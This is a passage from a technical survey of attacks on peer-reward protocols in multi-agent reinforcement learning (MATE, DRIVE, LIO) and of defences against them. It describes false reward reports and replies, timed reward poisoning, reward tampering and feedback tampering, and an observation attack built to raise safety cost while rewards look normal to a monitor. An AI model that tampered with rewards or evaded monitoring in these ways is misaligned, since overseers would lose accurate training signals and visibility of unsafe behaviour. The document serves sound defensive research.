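Phan and colleagues also let messages fail at random. An exchange has four steps (sending a token, receiving it, sending the reply and receiving the reply), and each step fails with the same probability. At a failure rate of 40% per step, about 13% of exchanges are completed. At 80%, 4% of tokens arrive and about one exchange in 600 is completed.

In the Coin game, cooperation declined once the failure rate reached 10%, but even at 80% at least half the coins that MATE agents collected were their own colour, compared with an average of a quarter for players who ignore colour. The share for LIO agents ranged from 30% to 40%, and at a failure rate of 80% their collective return fell below that of agents moving at random. In Harvest, MATE was largely unaffected by failure rates up to 40%. At 80% its results fell sharply but were still the best on every measure except equality,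 which was worse than for random movement.

Surprisingly, cooperation survived even though few exchanges were completed. The way MATE treats missing replies may have affected the results. In the published pseudocode, an agent that sends a token and receives no reply still adds 1 to its reward. If the experiments used the same rule, agents treated a lost negative reply as a positive one.

These failures were random, but an attacker can choose which messages to block. An attacker that blocked only complaints could remove the penalty for defecting with far fewer lost messages. The random-loss results are therefore evidence about unreliable networks but provide little evidence about deliberate interference.

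### False messages in DRIVE

DRIVE agents report their rewards to their neighbours instead of sending tokens, and the neighbours reply with the difference between those rewards and their own averages. Altmann and colleagues analyse what happens when agents break these rules, but they have not tested this in experiments.

Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly defects against a cooperator. The first three rows below follow their analysis, and the last adds a case that they do not consider:

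| What happens | Defector's total reward | Cooperator's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the protocol | −3 | 0 |
| The defector doesn't send its reward | 0 | −3 |
| The cooperator doesn't reply | 0 | −3 |
| The defector reports −3 instead of 0 | 0 | −3 |

Altmann and colleagues argue that a defector gains no stable advantage by withholding its reward, because it gives up the benefits of mutual adjustment. But in this game the adjustment between two steady cooperators is zero, so those benefits are hard to find. A better reason is that the cooperator, no longer compensated, will learn to defect too.

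Their discussion of false requests covers only agents that send a request while doing badly. An agent could also send a request at the right time but report a false reward. If a defector claims to have received −3, the same as its victim's average, the victim replies with zero and there is no penalty. The defector appears to follow every rule, and detecting the lie would require access to its actual reward.

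False replies are more dangerous because DRIVE uses only the lowest reply, so one dishonest neighbour can override all the honest ones. If an agent cooperates but always replies with −3, its partner gets −1 − 3 = −4 for cooperating and 0 − 3 = −3 for defecting, so defecting is better again. A lower reply would reduce both totals equally, and the protocol sets no minimum. In MATE, by contrast, a rejection can subtract at most one token.

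In both MATE and DRIVE, an agent sends a request only when it is doing at least as well as expected, so the liar can also use requests to time its attack. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling radio equipment with a single learning agent, describes a similar attack. The attacker waits until the agent is performing well, then shrinks its reward or reverses the sign, so that the agent learns to treat good actions as harmful. That attacker has to estimate how well the agent is doing, which agents in MATE and DRIVE reveal through their requests.

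### How many honest neighbours are enough

In a larger group, if one neighbour stays silent, another can deliver the penalty. Altmann and colleagues state that DRIVE penalises defectors as long as the agents that follow the protocol form a dominating set, meaning that every agent either follows the protocol or has a neighbour that does. They conclude that the number of non-compliant agents a group can tolerate is its size minus the size of its smallest dominating set.

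The condition in their formula is stricter than this. It requires every agent, including those that follow the protocol, to have a compliant neighbour. Suppose five agents each communicate only with a sixth at the centre. The central agent is a dominating set by itself, but if it is the only one that follows the protocol, nobody will penalise it for defecting. In a fully connected group of twelve, the smallest dominating set is a single agent, so the weaker condition would allow eleven agents to break the protocol, while the stricter one allows ten.

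Even the stricter condition isn't enough to deter every defector. Deterrence also requires the defector to send its true reward and the replying neighbour to have a low enough average. If the only honest neighbour averages −1, it replies to a defector's 0 with −1, and the defector ends up with −1, the same as for mutual cooperation. The penalty cancels the gain from defecting but gives the agent no reason to prefer cooperation.

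The condition also protects only against agents that stay silent. Altmann and colleagues apply the threshold to adversaries that never reply truthfully, but an adversary that lies can still supply the lowest reply. If ten agents in a group of twelve were silent, the two honest agents could still penalise each other, whereas a single liar could penalise everyone who cooperates. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that false replies are a weakness of the protocol.

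### Which defences have evidence

No defence covers all of these attacks, and only a few have faced an adversary in experiments with peer rewards.

| Attack | Defence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very large false rewards | A limit set by the recipient | Not tested against a false sender |
| Incentives that leave the recipient worse off | Rejecting rewards | Tested in one small game, where cooperation also stopped |
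| Refusing to act, or minimising reward | Spare agents | Tested with one adversary in the Escape Room |
| Silence | Other neighbours that still reply | Tested with one deviating agent in MATE; theory only for DRIVE |
| Unequal tokens | Agreeing on an average | Tested with honest agents only |
| Repeated bad faith | Trust scores | Tested for advice, not for rewards |
| False reports | Random audits | Proposed for DRIVE; simulated in another field |
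| False or unfunded transfers | A central clearing unit | Proposed for robots; related rules analysed in another field |

**Limits on incentives** are the simplest of these. LIO already has one, but it is part of the sender's network, so an adversary can ignore it and the recipient would have to enforce the limit itself. In the noise example above, a limit of 3 would solve the problem completely, because a constant of 3 acts as a baseline and reduces the noise from 1.25 to 0.25. With a limit of 2 in the Escape Room, an agent at an open door would get 12 for leaving at once and 10 for never leaving. The lever agent would still get more by waiting (10) than by pulling at once (1).

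A limit on reward size doesn't stop small, well-targeted rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an adversary can change the recipient's choice by sending a reward of just over 1 for an action, well within LIO's limit of 3. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that calculates the smallest reward changes needed to make agents that learn together from recorded data behave as the attacker wants. A fixed limit also has to suit the scale of the environment's rewards.

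Agreeing on a common token, as in MEDIATE, prevents the loss of cooperation that Altmann and colleagues found when two agents used unequal tokens. However, MEDIATE averages the agents' tokens, so one agent can easily distort the result by reporting a false value. If five agents hold tokens of 1 and a sixth claims 50, the average is about 9. The others can't tell who lied because individual tokens stay private. A median would be harder to distort, but MEDIATE's method calculates only sums.

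Experiments directly support using spare agents, but these agents help only when another agent fails to do its part. They don't protect against false rewards, because an adversary can send those to the spare agents too.

Nikkhoo and colleagues propose two further measures without testing them. Agents could keep exploring independently of the collaboration protocol, which might stop them from getting stuck after a false reward. Designers could also change a task so that it needs fewer robots, which has much the same effect as adding spare ones.

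### Refusing a reward

*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis, tested whether letting agents reject incentives protects them from exploitation. It gave LIO agents a "reject reward" action and measured exploitation as the return an agent would have earned as an independent learner minus its return with incentives, or zero if that difference is negative.

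The test used a two-player Escape Room in which the door was worth 1.1 instead of 10. Independent learners stayed at the start and got 0. With ordinary LIO, one agent took the reward at the door while the other kept pulling the lever after the incentives had stopped, which left it worse off than if it had never cooperated. Once the agents could reject rewards, both stayed at the start, which ended the cooperation as well as the exploitation.

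Rejection may not always have this effect, because the test left very little room for a fair payment. The lever agent needs more than 1 to be better off, and the door agent loses if it pays more than 1.1. In the original game, any payment between 1 and 10 would work.

The rejection rule also made cooperation harder. An agent that gave a reward lost the full amount even when the recipient rejected it. Early in training, agents reject at random. If the lever agent rejected half the rewards it was offered, rewards at LIO's limit of 2 would bring it an average of 1, which only offsets the penalty for pulling the lever.

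Treating rejection as an ordinary action creates a deeper problem. LIO's incentives are never negative, so rejecting one never raises the agent's total reward at that step. Rejection may bring a better offer later, after the giver has learned that small incentives fail. The agent therefore faces the same delay that prevents agents from learning to give. Chelărescu suggests a similar remedy, in which the recipient calculates how accepting a reward would change its own future policy.

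Letting agents reject rewards also can't protect an agent that gives away too much. In Cleanup, Chelărescu found that the LIO agent that cleaned ended with about 100, while the one that picked apples and rewarded it for cleaning ended with −60. Independent learners got about 5 each. A fairer rule would return rejected rewards to the giver and let either agent stop the exchange, but nobody appears to have tested that combination.

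### Trust scores

An agent could learn which senders to believe. The closest experiment, in *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023), is on advice. Each agent practises in its own copy of the same environment and asks the others what they would do in its position. It keeps a trust score for each adviser, based on the reward it received after following the advice plus the return it expected from then on. It follows advisers with higher scores more often.

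In one test, agents searched for a goal at the edge of a room while an adversary always advised them to move away from the goal. The immediate reward was zero for both good and bad advice, so an agent that looked only one step ahead couldn't tell them apart. When trust scores included expected future reward, the agents learned to ignore the adversary and still did better than an agent learning alone.

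Trust is harder to measure when the message is itself a reward, because the agent has to know what the incentive is worth before it can judge the sender. An agent can check advice against its environment reward, but an incentive changes the total reward it would use for the check. If a sender defects while giving a signal of 1.5 for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a score based on the recipient's total reward would make the sender look helpful, and only a score based on environment reward would reveal the problem. If the 1.5 were a real payment, however, the second score would make the sender look harmful even though the deal left the recipient better off.

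The agents in the advice experiment also had no conflict of interest, since each played in a separate environment. In a social dilemma, a sender could build trust with useful rewards and exploit it later.

### Audits and clearing units

Altmann and colleagues suggest random audits to make DRIVE more robust. An auditor would occasionally compare the rewards an agent reported with those it received. Suppose an owner gains 1 per round by having its agent cheat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the auditor checks each round with probability q. To deter this, the fine must be greater than 1/q, so checking one round in ten requires a fine above 10. The auditor also needs a trustworthy record of the environment's rewards and the power to collect fines, which a simple exchange of messages between neighbours doesn't provide.

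*AME* (2026) studies a related design for markets that pay people and companies for contributing to generative AI. It simulates random audits, financial penalties and reputation among 100 agents over 500 rounds. The agents choose whether to work honestly and are typically audited with a probability of about one in ten. The simulation is relevant to whether audits can deter cheating, but its agents don't send one another rewards that change what they learn, so it can't replace a test of DRIVE.

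A central clearing unit would go further by handling every transfer. Nikkhoo and colleagues propose that such a unit could manage the robots' policies and reward exchanges. It could deduct each incentive from the sender's account and block any that exceeds the balance. Sending 50 per step would then lower the sender's reward by up to 250 per episode for each recipient, which would deter a selfish agent. A saboteur that doesn't care about its own reward could continue only until its account was empty.

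Rewards also have to be calculated honestly. *SettleFL* (2026) addresses this for federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. An aggregator calculates how much each participant should receive, and participants can challenge the result. A successful challenger collects a penalty from the aggregator, while a false challenger pays one. Every challenge has a fee, so the penalty paid to a successful challenger has to exceed it. Otherwise, participants would prefer to let someone else check, which is the same kind of free-rider problem that affects peer punishment.

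An audit or a clearing unit can check messages and transfers, but it cannot make an agent pull the lever, so a task that depends on every agent remains vulnerable to one that refuses to act.

### Reward tampering

In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that produces its own reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish changing the reward function from manipulating its inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the people who train its reward model.

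In the attacks above, one agent usually interferes with another's reward. For example, a false report to an inequity-averse neighbour corrupts an input to the neighbour's reward function. Peer rewards make such interference easier because they are designed to let agents change what others learn.

Agents can also end up doing something close to feedback tampering without an attacker. In Harvest, the MATE agents stood idle and exchanged large tokens. They all followed the protocol, but they got their reward from one another and had little incentive left to do the task.

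Everitt and colleagues try to design agents so that tampering doesn't help them achieve their objective. LIO does this in part, because its incentive function learns only from the giver's environment reward, so attracting rewards from other agents doesn't serve its objective. Without this separation, Dong and colleagues' agents rewarded one another indiscriminately. LIO's separation protects only the incentive function, since the policy still trains on every reward the agent receives.

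### Doing without a reward channel

Removing the channel through which agents reward each other prevents false rewards, such as a reward of 50 for standing still. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies agents that must learn to cooperate without choosing their partners or changing their rewards. Each agent models its opponent's behaviour and uses the model to encourage cooperation. However, these agents lack the direct influence that lets a LIO agent change its partner's choice even in a single round.

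Agents can still face interference through their observations. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that slightly alters some agents' observations in a team. One version searches for changes that lead the team towards actions with a higher predicted task reward, because in some environments those actions are also closer to breaking a safety limit. The task reward can then look normal while the safety cost rises, so a defence that monitors only rewards could miss the attack.
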